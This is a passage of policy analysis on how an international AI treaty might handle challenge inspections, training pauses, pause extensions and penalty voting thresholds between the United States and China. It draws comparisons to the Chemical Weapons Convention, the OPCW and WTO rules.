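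Accusers could also misuse a low threshold. An American company could lose its lead if its training were paused for a month, so China would have a motive to keep raising suspicions. American officials would have the same motive against Chinese companies. The MIRI draft limits challenge inspections to 20 per party per year, and a treaty could similarly cap pauses. It could also make accusers pay compensation for charges that proved baseless. Expert screening should stop the weakest requests, but the experts might approve doubtful ones because they would fear being blamed for a missed breach more than for an unnecessary pause.

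Easy inspections would also worry both powers because they could expose secrets more valuable than the trade secrets at a chemical plant. Inspectors at an AI laboratory might see a model whose stolen copy would be worth billions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information, and they let the inspected state reject individual inspectors. The United States and China both accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention that they could not veto alone. It is uncertain whether they would do so for AI, because no state has ever requested one of those inspections under the convention.

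Members might also keep extending a pause to avoid voting on the breach itself, as the OPCW's Council put off difficult decisions for years. A limit of one or two extensions would force a decision, but the accused state would know how long it had to wait. A power with two firm allies and four nervous abstainers could wait out the extensions, escape a finding and start again.

A high voting threshold for penalties would restrain the council more than its strongest members, which can impose restrictions on their own. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres, without needing a treaty or a finding, AsiaOne reported. China can restrict rare earth exports in the same way. A treaty could require both to hold back such measures until the council had voted, as WTO rules do for trade retaliation. Each would then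 give up the freedom to act at any time in return for a vote it might lose, and a higher threshold for penalties would make that exchange less attractive.
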